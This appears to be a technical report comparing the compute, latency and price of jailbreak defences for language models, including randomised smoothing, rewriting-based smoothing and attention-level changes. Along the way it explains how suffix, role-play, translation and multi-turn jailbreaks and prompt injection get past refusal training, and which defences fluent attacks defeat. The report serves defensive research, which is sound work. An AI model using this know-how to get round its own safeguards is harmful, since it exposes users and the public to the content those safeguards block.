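# The inference cost of defending language models against jailbreaks: built-in defences compared with randomised smoothing and other run-time methods

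## What a jailbreak defence does and what it can cost

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past that training, or, in the words of the US standards agency NIST (2025), an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". A jailbreak defence is any measure that makes such prompts fail more often. Some defences change the model. Others leave the model unchanged and either run it several times on altered copies of the prompt or use a second model to check for harmful text.

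All of these defences take computation, but at different times. Retraining a model takes a lot of computation once and then adds little or nothing per answer, while running the model ten times takes ten times as much computation for every answer. This recurring computation, the inference cost, is large for a service with many users because the defence usually has to run on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

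### Attacks and how researchers score them

A suffix attack appends a string of characters to a harmful request. A search algorithm picks the characters, typically to make the model begin its reply with words of agreement. The standard example, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient, 2023), uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output. The resulting strings tend to be unreadable. Other jailbreaks are written in ordinary language. They may use role-play, an instruction never to refuse, a translation into a language that the safety training barely covered, or a conversation that starts innocently and drifts towards the forbidden subject. A second language model can write and refine such prompts automatically. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails, that filters for improbable text catch only the unreadable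 suffixes.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights (its learned numbers) and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send prompts and read replies. This distinction is blurred because suffixes found on one model often work on another. NIST notes that attackers can therefore use openly released models to develop attacks on closed ones. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the attack on another model, or on an undefended copy, and then uses it on the defended system. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack against the defended system itself. A low success rate for transfer attacks is weaker evidence that a defence works than a low success rate for adaptive attacks, because nobody has yet tried to get round the defence.

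The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer. A judge decides which answers count as harmful. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) lists the options then in use: a check for a particular phrase in the reply, a language model, a trained classifier, or human labellers. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge" and is common for computer security surveys, measures a judge's error as the gap between its success rate and the rate from human labels. Success rates from different judges are therefore not directly comparable. Relative reductions are not directly comparable either, because they leave out the starting rate. A fall from 50% to 5% and a fall from 10% to 1% are both 90% reductions.

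A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so evaluators also measure over-refusal, usually as the share of harmless prompts that the defended system blocks. Over-refusal can take milder forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable* product page, many queries on biology and cybersecurity go to a less capable model when the safeguards flag them, so a legitimate user may get a weaker answer instead of none.

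Claims about defences are either certified or empirical. A certified claim rests on a proof, called a certificate, that the defence holds with at least a stated probability against every attack in a defined class. An empirical claim covers only the attacks used in testing.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill. For each token, every attention layer (the part of the network that lets one token draw on others) computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the server stores in the KV cache. The model then generates its response one token at a time, adding each new token's keys and values to the cache. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that without the cache the model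 would have to reprocess the entire text at every step.

A language model performs about two operations per parameter (a learned number) for each token, one multiplication and one addition, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*. A model with 13 billion parameters therefore needs about 26 billion operations per token, or 39 trillion for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500. In a model with typical proportions, about three quarters of each layer's parameters are in the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, and a quarter are in the attention matrices.

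The step that weighs tokens against one another has no parameters, so its compute comes on top of the matrix work. Relative to that work, it adds T/(8D), where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the width of the model, or how many numbers represent each token. For a width of 4,096 and a text of 1,000 tokens, that is about 3%. A defence confined to this step, such as ProAttention (a replacement attention layer that gives less weight to outlying tokens), affects only this small part of the compute, while a defence that reruns the model repeats the whole computation.

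The speed of arithmetic determines how long prefill takes, while generation is limited by reading from memory. For each new token, the chip must fetch the weights from memory and uses them only once, which leaves its arithmetic units idle (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). It must also read the KV cache at every step. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of KV cache management, notes that the two phases therefore favour different hardware settings. Operators use the idle units by generating answers to many requests together, in a batch. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck for the matrix work on Google's TPU v5e chip at about 240 sequences. Below that, an extra sequence lengthens each step by little more than the time needed to read its own cache.

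### Where a defence acts and who can use it

| Where it acts | What the defender does | Cost on each answer | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Replaces operations inside the network | Extra operations in every pass | Holders of the weights |
| Weights | Retrains the model, same architecture | None per token | Holders of the weights |
| Prompt | Adds safety instructions or rewords the request | Extra input tokens, sometimes an extra model call | Any API customer |
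| Repeated runs | Runs the model on several altered copies and combines the results | One full run per copy | Any API customer |
| Separate classifier | Has another model read the prompt, the answer or both | One or more passes of that model | Any API customer |
| Probe | Reads the main model's internal activations with a very small classifier | A very small calculation | Holders of the weights |

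In this report, an API customer is someone who pays to send prompts to a model on a provider's servers and cannot see its internals. The developer has the weights, as does anyone who downloads an openly released model. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which gives them partial access to defences that otherwise require the weights. Methods that intervene as the model picks each token, e.g., by making safe continuations more likely, mostly need access to the model's internals.

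Xu and colleagues sort 20 published defences by when they need extra computation. Seven need it during training, ten add a single round of work at run time, and three add several rounds. One of those three is SmoothLLM, the 2023 method of Robey and colleagues, which randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt. A single round can range from adding a line of safety instructions to running a full pass of another language model. None of the 20 defences changes the model's architecture, which suggests that this branch of the research is small.

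The requirements researchers set for a defence can determine in advance whether built-in or run-time methods look more attractive. Robey and colleagues set four: a defence should stop attacks, including adaptive ones; keep the model useful; avoid retraining and use few queries; and work with any model, open or closed. A defence built into the network fails the last two, however cheap it is to run. Those two requirements are fair for an API customer, but a developer who trains new models anyway has less reason to accept them. For the developer, the cost per answer may matter more than the cost of one more training run.

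Run-time defences also have weaknesses. NIST warns that combining outputs from several altered prompts multiplies the number of queries and may lower the quality of the answer. It also warns that classifiers can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. An attacker who holds the weights can run the model without the classifier or fine-tune it to stop refusing. Xu and colleagues' comparison considers only attackers who work through prompts.

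Deployed systems seldom rely on just one of these measures. The International AI Safety Report (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. The overheads add up, so it is more useful to measure how much each defence adds to a system that already has others.

### The units of cost

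*Operations* are the arithmetic steps performed. *Tokens* are the units of text that models read and write, including text that passes through any extra model. *Latency* is the time a user waits, both for the first token and between later ones. *Throughput* is the number of tokens a machine produces per second across all its users. *Memory* holds the weights of any additional model and the KV cache of every sequence in progress. *Energy* use depends on moving data as well as on arithmetic, so the number of operations alone does not determine it. *Money* is what the provider charges or what the hardware costs. *Training cost* is the one-time expense of training, before the model answers any prompts.

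These can move far apart, as a small calculation shows. Take a 13-billion-parameter model, a variant of Llama 2 with a KV cache a fifth of the original size, on eight TPU v5e chips, and suppose that nothing else is running. How To Scale Your Model gives a lower bound for the time of one generation step in small batches:

step time = (batch size × KV cache per sequence + size of the weights) ÷ memory bandwidth

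The weights take up 26 gigabytes and the cache for a 1,000-token prompt and its answer only about 0.2, so a step for ten sequences reads only slightly more data than a step for one. By this formula, a step takes about 4.0 milliseconds for one sequence and 4.3 for ten. Prefill time grows tenfold, from roughly 0.02 to 0.16 seconds, because arithmetic speed limits it. In total, a 500-token answer takes about 2.0 seconds for a single run and 2.3 seconds for ten in parallel.

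Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, one run with the same numbers of tokens costs 2.8 cents and ten runs cost 28 cents. A million requests would cost $28,000 with one run each and $280,000 with ten. Using ten runs also lengthens the wait by about 0.3 seconds.

The ten copies took almost no extra time here, but longer texts can increase the delay. At 8,192 tokens per sequence, the textbook's step time rises from 4.17 milliseconds for one sequence to 5.60 for eight, or from 4.98 to 12.13 with the original, larger cache. Demand from other customers matters more. The ten copies added so little time because the machine was otherwise idle, and providers try hard to avoid idle machines. On a server with room for 64 sequences, ten copies per request leave room for six users. The defence can also delay the first token.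 If the system has to compare complete answers before it returns one, the user sees nothing for 2.3 seconds, whereas an undefended model would begin to reply almost at once.

Caching discounts reduce only part of the cost. OpenAI charges a lower rate for input that begins exactly like a recent request. In its own example, sending the same opening in ten requests costs 2.15 times the price of sending it once, instead of ten times. Random changes to the prompt end the discount from the first altered token onwards, so only unaltered text before that point, such as a long set of standing instructions, still qualifies. Output tokens, which account for 20 of the 28 cents above, are not discounted. Reducing latency can also cost money. Anthropic sells a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price.

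Researchers report overhead in different ways. Wang and colleagues report the extra delay in seconds and the extra peak memory. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of defences for AI-controlled robots, reports a latency ratio, which is the time with the guardrail divided by the time without it, so 1.0 means no overhead. The ten parallel runs above would have an extra delay of 0.3 seconds and a latency ratio of about 1.15. A fixed delay raises the ratio only slightly when answers are long, but substantially when they are short. If a robot must wait for a check before every movement, the delay can make it act less often.

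How training compute compares with run-time compute depends on the number of requests served. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, three times the figure for inference. If a developer retrains a model on 10 million tokens of refusals and harmless conversation, the training takes as much compute as serving 30 million tokens, or 20,000 requests of the size used above. A defence that runs the model ten times adds nine full runs to each request, so it would use the same amount of extra compute after about 2,200 requests, which a busy service may receive within minutes. This estimate leaves out the work of collecting the data and checking the result. The training must also be repeated for each new model because, as Xu and colleagues stress, a defence trained into one set of weights does not carry over to the next.

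## How randomised smoothing works and how many model calls it needs

Randomised smoothing started as a defence for image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed PixelDP, a provable defence that used random noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its present name and a tighter guarantee.

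Take a classifier f and an image x. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f would give most often if x came with random noise:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is highest, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here ε is a separate random amount for each pixel value, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so the change barely affects how often each label comes up. If one label comes up clearly more often than the others, a small enough change cannot stop it from being the most common. The certificate for image classifiers gives an exact limit on the size of that change.

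Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them by running f on many noisy copies and counting the labels. If no label leads by enough, the smoothed classifier gives no answer. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds to make a prediction from 100 copies, and the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images. That share fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. Proving that a prediction would survive small changes took about 100,000 copies and 110 seconds per image.

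That many copies would be impractical for a chatbot, because a language model runs once for every token of its answer to each copy, whereas an image classifier runs only once per copy. Smoothing for language models therefore uses far fewer copies, typically 20 at most in SmoothLLM. Cohen and colleagues also relied on training the classifier on noisy images so that it could still recognise them. SmoothLLM omits this step because it has to work with models that the defender cannot retrain, so the model sees damaged text that its training did not prepare it for.

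### The SmoothLLM algorithm

Robey and colleagues had to change two parts of the image method. Text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter, so they replace or add whole characters. And two answers to the same question rarely match word for word, so there are no labels to count until a judge has reduced each answer to a yes or a no. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and alter a share q of the characters in each copy at random.
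2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Have a judge label each answer 1 (jailbroken) or 0 (safe).
4. Take a vote. If the share of 1s is above a threshold γ, normally 1/2, the result is "jailbroken". Otherwise, including in a tie, it is "safe".
5. Pick at random one of the answers that agree with the vote, and return it to the user.

There are three ways to alter a copy. The prompt "Summarise the history of Lisbon" has 31 characters, so with q at 10% the algorithm puts three random characters into each copy, drawn from an alphabet of 100. A *swap* overwrites three scattered characters, as in "SummaQise the hist4ry of Li&bon". An *insertion* adds three and keeps the originals, as in "Summar$ise the hisPtory of Lisb7on". A *patch* overwrites three neighbouring characters, as in "Summarise the x9Qtory of Lisbon". All three can affect any part of the prompt because the defender does not know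 whether or where it contains an attack.

In the fifth step, a "jailbroken" vote makes the system return an answer that the judge has labelled as jailbroken. This makes sense with the simplest judge, which searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and labels every answer without them as jailbroken. Even a normal answer about Lisbon gets a 1. The vote therefore decides whether the system answers or refuses, and blocking every "jailbroken" result would block nearly all harmless requests. With a judge that recognises harmful content, an operator would have little reason to return the answer and could refuse instead.

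Robey and colleagues also tried a variant intended to give better answers to harmless prompts. It raises γ to (N − 1)/N, so the vote is "safe" unless the judge labels every answer as jailbroken. After a safe vote, the model answers the original prompt. This avoids giving the user an answer to a garbled prompt, but requires one more generation. As described, the variant would let suffix attacks through, because if the model refuses the altered copies, the vote is safe and the model then receives the intact attack. However, the variant's published attack success rates are about as low as those for ordinary SmoothLLM, so the code that produced them probably differs from the written description.

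### Why it stops suffix attacks better than ordinary-language attacks

GCG builds a suffix through many small substitutions, and the suffix depends on an exact sequence of tokens. Changing one character can split a token into several others, so light noise gives the model a noticeably different sequence. Robey and colleagues altered 10% of the characters in GCG suffixes. Some types of change cut the attack success rate to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and about half on Llama 2, two open models released in 2023.

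The harmful request in front of the suffix withstands the changes better, because a model can usually read a sentence with a few typing errors. An altered copy therefore tends to contain a readable request and a broken suffix, and the model refuses it as it would have refused the request alone. The attacked prompts on Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including a suffix of about 96, so a 10% swap changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix.

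The changes in a single altered copy may miss the characters the attack depends on, so SmoothLLM takes a vote across several copies. Suppose each copy has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, independently of the others. The probability of a safe vote is then 96% with two copies, 99.4% with ten and 99.9% with twenty. If each copy has only a 40% chance, the probabilities are 64%, 37% and 24%. Extra copies make the vote more likely to match the more common outcome, so they help only if each copy is more likely than not to defeat the attack.

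Noise is much less likely to disarm an attack written in ordinary language. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, call a jailbreak semantic if it is fluent text and contains no short passage whose removal would disarm it. For example, a request written as a scene in a novel is still legible after a few typing errors. In their audit of defences on six open models, character noise even raised the success rate of such attacks. The attackers did not know which defence they faced, so the noise failed against attacks that were not designed to get round it.

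Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM roughly halved the success rate of PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4. PAIR is an ordinary-language attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. More noise might disrupt more of these attacks, but it also damages harmless questions and can lead the judge to misclassify replies. At q = 20%, the models often replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words, and the keyword judge counted this as a jailbreak because it contained no apology or refusal.

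### Counting the cost

SmoothLLM needs N generations and N judgements for each request. A keyword search can make the judgements with almost no compute, but Robey and colleagues also used GPT-4 and Llama Guard, a safety classifier that is itself a language model. With a model as judge, ten copies require 20 model calls, or 21 in the variant that finishes by answering the original prompt.

The table shows the cost for a 200-token prompt and a 400-token answer. It uses the 13-billion-parameter model and the Claude Fable 5.2 prices from the previous section, and assumes a keyword judge in every row but the last.

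| | Undefended | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens read | 200 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Answer tokens written | 400 | 800 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Operations (trillions) | 15.6 | 31.2 | 156 | 312 |
| Price (cents) | 1.8 | 3.5 | 17.6 | 35.2 |
| Price with a final answer to the original prompt (cents) | – | 5.3 | 19.4 | 37.0 |
| Extra tokens read by a model judge | – | 1,200 | 6,000 | 12,000 |

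The prompt figures are slightly too low, because misspelled words break into more tokens than correct ones. The last row assumes that the judge reads each prompt with its answer and gives a very short verdict. A judge as large as the main model would then roughly double the operations but raise the price by only about a quarter, since providers charge much less for input tokens than for output tokens. A judge with one billion parameters would increase the operations by less than a tenth.

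The full multiple applies mainly to harmless requests. When the model refuses a copy, it usually writes a sentence or two instead of 400 tokens, so a blocked attack takes less compute than a harmless request. Robey and colleagues argue that attackers bear most of the computational burden, because GCG makes about 256,000 queries to find one suffix. But a defender using ten copies makes nine extra runs on every request, which add up to 256,000 after about 28,000 requests. The defender's runs are also longer, since each one generates a full answer, while most of GCG's queries only compute the probability of a short opening phrase.

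Running the copies in parallel saves waiting time. On an Nvidia A100 chip, Robey and colleagues measured about 3.7 seconds per prompt for Vicuna with two swapped copies and 4.2 seconds with ten, so generating five times as many answers took 15% longer. For Llama 2 on an A6000, a less powerful chip, the same increase in copies raised the time by about a third, from 3.3 to 4.4 seconds. They gave no time for a single undefended run, so these figures do not show the total delay that the defence adds.

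Running the copies in parallel does not reduce the operations, the tokens or the bill, and the copies take up places in the batch that other users could use. The vote may also have to wait for the slowest answers. An operator could instead run the copies one after another and stop once the result is certain, which with ten copies takes at least five safe answers or six jailbroken ones. This would save up to half the computation, but the user would wait for at least five answers in a row.

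Prompt caching cannot reduce the cost much either. The discount ends at the first altered token because the stored keys and values of every later token depend on it. With a 10% swap, the first altered character comes after about ten characters on average, or two or three tokens. Patches allow more reuse because they leave everything before the altered stretch intact. At q = 10%, the server can reuse 45% of the prompt on average, provided it has already processed the original.

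In the example above, caching would save little anyway, because reading the prompts costs only 1.6 of the 17.6 cents. Caching matters more when users submit long documents. With a 20,000-token document and the same 400-token answer, a single run costs 17.6 cents, nearly all of it for reading, and ten swapped copies cost $1.76 with almost no caching discount.

### Semantic Smoothing

Random character changes can damage harmless prompts and leave fluent attacks intact. One remedy is to change the wording instead of the spelling. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps the copies, the judge and the vote but replaces the random changes with rewrites. The model itself corrects the spelling, puts the verbs in the past tense, substitutes synonyms, translates the prompt into French, summarises it, paraphrases it or reformats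 it with headings. It then answers the rewritten copies.

Different rewrites suit different prompts. Correcting the spelling changes much of a GCG suffix but little of a well-written story. A summary may drop the fictional setting and leave the bare request, which the model is more likely to refuse. Summaries also lose details that matter to harmless users, so Ji and colleagues trained a small network to choose the rewrites for each prompt. They trained it on examples, rewarding refusals of attacks and correct answers to harmless instructions. The network learned to favour summaries and reformatting for attacks. For harmless prompts, it tended to choose spelling and tense changes, which alter the text less.

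Ten copies now require ten rewrites, ten answers and ten judgements, for which Ji and colleagues used GPT-3.5, making 30 model calls plus one pass of the small network. If each rewrite is as long as the 200-token prompt, the rewrites raise the price in the running example from 17.6 to about 27 cents, excluding the judgements. The user also waits for 600 tokens in sequence instead of 400, even if the copies run in parallel, because the model must finish each rewrite before answering it.

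Ji and colleagues tested the method in early 2024 on 50 harmful requests, with ten copies for both smoothing methods. The results for transfer attacks on Vicuna, in per cent, were:

| | Undefended | SmoothLLM (swap) | Semantic Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| PAIR success | 100 | 46 | 20 |
| AutoDAN success | 100 | 56 | 26 |
| Harmless instructions followed | 46.8 | 18.7 | 44.2 |

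AutoDAN improves hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines prompts. The small network was trained on other GCG and PAIR prompts but on none from AutoDAN, so AutoDAN better tests whether the network's choices generalise. Semantic Smoothing's biggest gain over SmoothLLM was on harmless instructions, where it lost very little of the model's accuracy and SmoothLLM lost more than half. Attacks succeeded more often when they were adapted to the defence. PAIR then succeeded against Semantic Smoothing in 34% of cases and AutoDAN in 42%, compared with 48% and 56% against SmoothLLM.

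Semantic Smoothing uses an extra model call for every copy in this comparison, so the results do not show which method works better with the same amount of computation. Another result casts some doubt on whether using several copies helps. Ji and colleagues also tested an older defence that paraphrases the prompt once and answers it once. On Vicuna, GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN succeeded against this defence in 20%, 36% and 50% of cases. Against ten paraphrases with a vote, they succeeded in 12%, 40% and 52% of cases, which is better against GCG and slightly worse against the other two. GPT-3.5 wrote the single paraphrase and Vicuna wrote the ten, so a difference in paraphrase quality may have hidden some benefit of voting.

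Vicuna and GPT-3.5 are old models, and later evidence is less favourable. Pratap and colleagues included Semantic Smoothing in their 2026 audit and concluded that its premise fails for ordinary-language jailbreaks. When an attack depends on the meaning of the prompt, a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the attack. Summaries can help against a fictional frame only because they don't preserve all of the prompt's meaning.

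Later research has added steps to the method. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) first make random character or word changes to each copy, then have it rewritten into normal text. The random changes are meant to break the attack, and the rewriting is meant to spare the model the unfamiliar garbled text it receives in SmoothLLM. If most copies lead to an answer instead of a refusal, the model answers the original prompt for the user. With ten copies and a model as judge, a harmless request takes 31 calls, and in the running example the user waits for about 1,000 tokens in sequence. An operator could shorten the wait by starting the final answer at the same time as the copies and discarding it unless most copies lead to an answer.

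## How defences built into the model work and how many operations they add

A built-in defence changes some of the model's internal operations but, unlike SmoothLLM, runs the model only once per request. Most of the designs described here change attention, and one changes how the model represents its input.

### How ProAttention limits the influence of outlying tokens

For each token in a text, attention computes a weighted average. It compares the token with the tokens it can draw on, which gives attention weights a₁, a₂, …, a_N that add up to 1. It then averages those tokens' value vectors (the values held in the KV cache):

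z = Σ aⱼvⱼ

Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, start from the fact that this average solves a weighted least-squares problem. It is the point z with the smallest value of

Σ aⱼ‖vⱼ − z‖²

where ‖vⱼ − z‖ is the distance between a token's value and the average. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ aⱼ(z − vⱼ) = 0, and since the weights add up to 1, z must equal Σ aⱼvⱼ. Squaring makes large distances count heavily: a token ten times as far away adds a hundred times as much to the sum. One token with an extreme value can therefore pull the average a long way. Hou and colleagues found that attacks on text do increase these distances.

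The remedy comes from robust statistics, which limits the effect of outliers. It replaces the squared distance with a penalty ρ that grows more slowly, so that z minimises Σ aⱼρ(‖vⱼ − z‖). The Huber penalty equals the square (up to a constant factor) for distances below a threshold δ and grows linearly beyond it. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) is constant beyond a threshold γ, so a token farther than γ from z has no influence on it.

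These problems have no simple formula for the answer, so ProAttention approximates it in K steps. It starts with the ordinary average and repeatedly computes

z_new = Σ aⱼwⱼvⱼ ÷ Σ aⱼwⱼ

The extra weight wⱼ depends on the distance rⱼ between the token's value and the current estimate:

- Huber: wⱼ = min(1, δ/rⱼ)
- MCP: wⱼ = max(1/rⱼ − 1/γ, 0)

The formula comes from replacing each penalty with a parabola that touches it at the current distance and lies on or above it everywhere else. The point that minimises the sum of these parabolas is again a weighted average. Hou and colleagues prove that no step can increase the total penalty, but this does not certify the model against attacks.

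Take three tokens whose values are single numbers, 1, 2 and 12, with attention weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The ordinary average is 3.6, which is higher than both of the values that hold 80% of the attention. With the Huber penalty and δ = 1, three steps give:

| Step | Current estimate | Distances | Extra weights | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 2.60, 1.60, 8.40 | 0.38, 0.63, 0.12 | 2.20 |
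| 2 | 2.20 | 1.20, 0.20, 9.80 | 0.84, 1.00, 0.10 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.83, 0.17, 10.17 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.10 | 1.75 |

The exact solution is 1.75, and without the third token the average would be 1.5. If the third value were 112 instead of 12, the ordinary average would rise to 23.6. Three Huber steps would reduce that to 2.05, and the exact solution would still be 1.75.

MCP with γ = 4 drops the third token at the first step, because its distance of 8.4 is above the threshold. The estimates are then 1.74, 1.76 and 1.79, and further steps would move them closer to 2. MCP reweights even tokens that lie close together, so it keeps changing the average after the outlier is gone. Huber reweights only tokens at distances above δ, so it gives exactly the same result as ordinary attention when every distance is below δ. This difference probably explains why the best penalty depended on the model.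 MCP protected BERT, a small model from 2018, better than Huber did, but it reduced the much larger LLaMA's accuracy on ordinary text too much. Hou and colleagues therefore recommend Huber, or a mixture of the two, for large models.

ProAttention needs no retraining, but it protects whichever tokens hold most of the attention. If the outlier in the example had a weight of 0.6 and the other two values had weights of 0.2 each, the ordinary average would be 7.8, and three Huber steps would raise it to 10.3, closer to the outlier.

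In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured how much attention four open models paid to a harmful request during an attack, relative to the same request without one. During a GCG attack on Gemma 2 9B, the median of this ratio across heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. If a suffix takes most of the attention in some heads, ProAttention would treat the harmful request as the outlier in those heads. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it would fit the results on Vicuna, where ProAttention did much better against transfer attacks than against adaptive ones.

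### Counting ProAttention's operations

Let N be the number of tokens and D the width of the model. Comparing all tokens with one another takes N × N × D basic operations, each a multiplication and an addition. Averaging the values takes the same number, so ordinary attention takes two units of N × N × D operations. Each ProAttention step takes one unit for the distances and one for the new average. Hou and colleagues therefore count 1 + 2K units for K steps, including one for the attention weights. With their default of K = 3, the total is seven units, 3.5 times as many as ordinary attention.

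The published code takes slightly more operations than the formula gives because it also computes the ordinary average as a starting point. This brings the total to 2 + 2K units, or four times the ordinary amount at K = 3.

These multiples apply only to the attention core, which compares and averages tokens. Vicuna 7B, one of the models Hou and colleagues tested, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Each token passes through matrices with about 6.6 billion parameters, which takes 13.2 billion operations, counting multiplications and additions separately. For a token with T tokens of context, the attention core takes another 4 × T × 4,096 × 32 operations, and ProAttention adds 2.5 times that amount.

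By this calculation, which is not a measurement, ProAttention increases the whole model's operations by about 6% for the last token in a text of 600 tokens, 60% at 8,000 and 140% at 32,000. Earlier tokens have less context, so the average increase over the whole text is about 3%, 34% and 97%. These lower averages apply only if the software skips the pairs in which a token would attend to a later one, which the published code does not do.

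ProAttention cannot increase the number of operations by more than 250%, however long the text, because the attention core is only part of the total. It therefore always takes fewer operations than SmoothLLM with four copies. SmoothLLM with two copies takes fewer operations than ProAttention once the text exceeds about 17,000 tokens. ProAttention's overhead is also higher in mixture-of-experts models. These models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they do less matrix work and the attention core makes up a larger share of the total.

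### Why the measured time is higher

Hou and colleagues timed ProAttention on BERT, which has 110 million parameters. The model took 6.14 milliseconds per input without the defence, 9.04 with one step, 14.34 with three and 21.87 with six. Three steps thus increased the time by 134%, whereas the operation count above gives an increase of only 25% even at 512 tokens, the longest input BERT accepts.

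Much of the gap probably comes from the way graphics chips work. They multiply large matrices very quickly, but each ProAttention step also divides, clips and rescales a table with one number for every pair of tokens. The published code runs these operations separately (unfused), so the chip writes the table to memory after one operation and reads it back for the next. Starting each operation also takes a little time, which matters in a model as small as BERT.

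A larger model spends more of its time on matrix work, so the start-up times matter less, but the tables grow with the square of the text length. For 8,000 tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model, one table for all 32 heads of a single layer takes 4.1 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Standard attention software such as FlashAttention works through the table in blocks and never stores all of it. The published ProAttention code needs the complete table as its input, so an operator would have to write new software to get the same memory saving.

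Memory traffic usually limits the speed of generation, and ProAttention rereads the stored values at every step. For a single user, memory traffic increases by the same proportion as operations, because a 16-bit parameter takes two bytes and requires two operations. In a batch of sixteen users, the weights are read once for everyone but each user has a separate KV cache, so at 600 tokens each, ProAttention would increase memory traffic by 69% instead of 6%. For short texts, a program that kept the values on the chip between steps could avoid much of this increase.

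### Cheaper changes to attention

Hu and colleagues propose Attention Sharpening, a defence that adjusts attention without repeating the average. Attention normally turns each comparison score sᵢ into a weight proportional to exp(sᵢ). Attention Sharpening uses exp(sᵢ/τ) instead, with a temperature τ below 1, which moves attention towards the highest-scoring tokens in the prompt. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top token normally gets 67% of the attention, but at τ = 0.4 it gets 92%.

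Hu and colleagues hope that the sharpened attention will focus on the harmful request and trigger a refusal. If it focuses on the surrounding text instead, the model may give the request too little weight and fail to answer it.

They count no extra computation, but their formula needs a second exponential for each pair of tokens because it keeps the prompt's total share of attention constant. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this adds less than 1% to the attention core's computation.

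Hu and colleagues tested sharpening on attack prompts that had all succeeded against four undefended open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Sharpening reduced the average attack success rate to 51%, and SmoothLLM with 20 runs reduced it to 29%. But SmoothLLM lowered the quality of answers to harmless prompts much more. GPT-4 preferred its answers to reference answers in 66% of cases, compared with 81% for sharpening and 83% for the undefended models. The researchers had meant to tune the defences to the same attack success rate, but SmoothLLM stopped more attacks. A lighter setting might have reduced its answer quality less, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to SmoothLLM.

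*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) strengthens or weakens individual attention heads. It learns which heads to adjust, 20% of them by default, and learns a rule for each that computes a multiplier from the token the model is processing. The rest of the model stays frozen. The method acts only while the model reads the prompt, and its effect reaches the answer through the KV cache.

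In a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 heads, the method adds about 26,000 parameters. By a rough count, it also adds 160,000 operations per prompt token, an increase of about 0.001%. Across five open models, the average measured time per answer rose by 2.6%, from 196.93 to 202.07 milliseconds, which is still small but larger than expected from the operation count.

With AttentionSwitch, the five models refused 96.6% of attack prompts on average after training on only 30 examples, compared with 71.2% without a defence. Against adaptive versions of GCG and PAIR, the refusal rate rose from 59% to 85%. Results varied between models, and the defence made little difference for Llama 3.1 8B against adaptive PAIR, where the refusal rate rose from 71% to 78%.

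Obidov and colleagues also timed DDPO, an earlier method of theirs that adds a learned vector to the input of a middle layer. It trained faster than AttentionSwitch but took 226.94 milliseconds per answer, 15% longer than the model took with no defence.

### ASIDE: marking data inside the model

ASIDE changes the input to the first layer and addresses prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is only supposed to process, such as an email it has been asked to summarise, and the user is often the victim. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the harmful request is itself the instruction.

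A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "delete" normally has the same embedding in a user's command as in a quoted email, so the model has to work out from context which one to obey. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged. The rotation takes the numbers in pairs and turns each (x, y) into (−y, x), so (3, 1, −2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, −5, −2). This adds no parameters and, in a model with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, takes 2,048 sign changes per data token.

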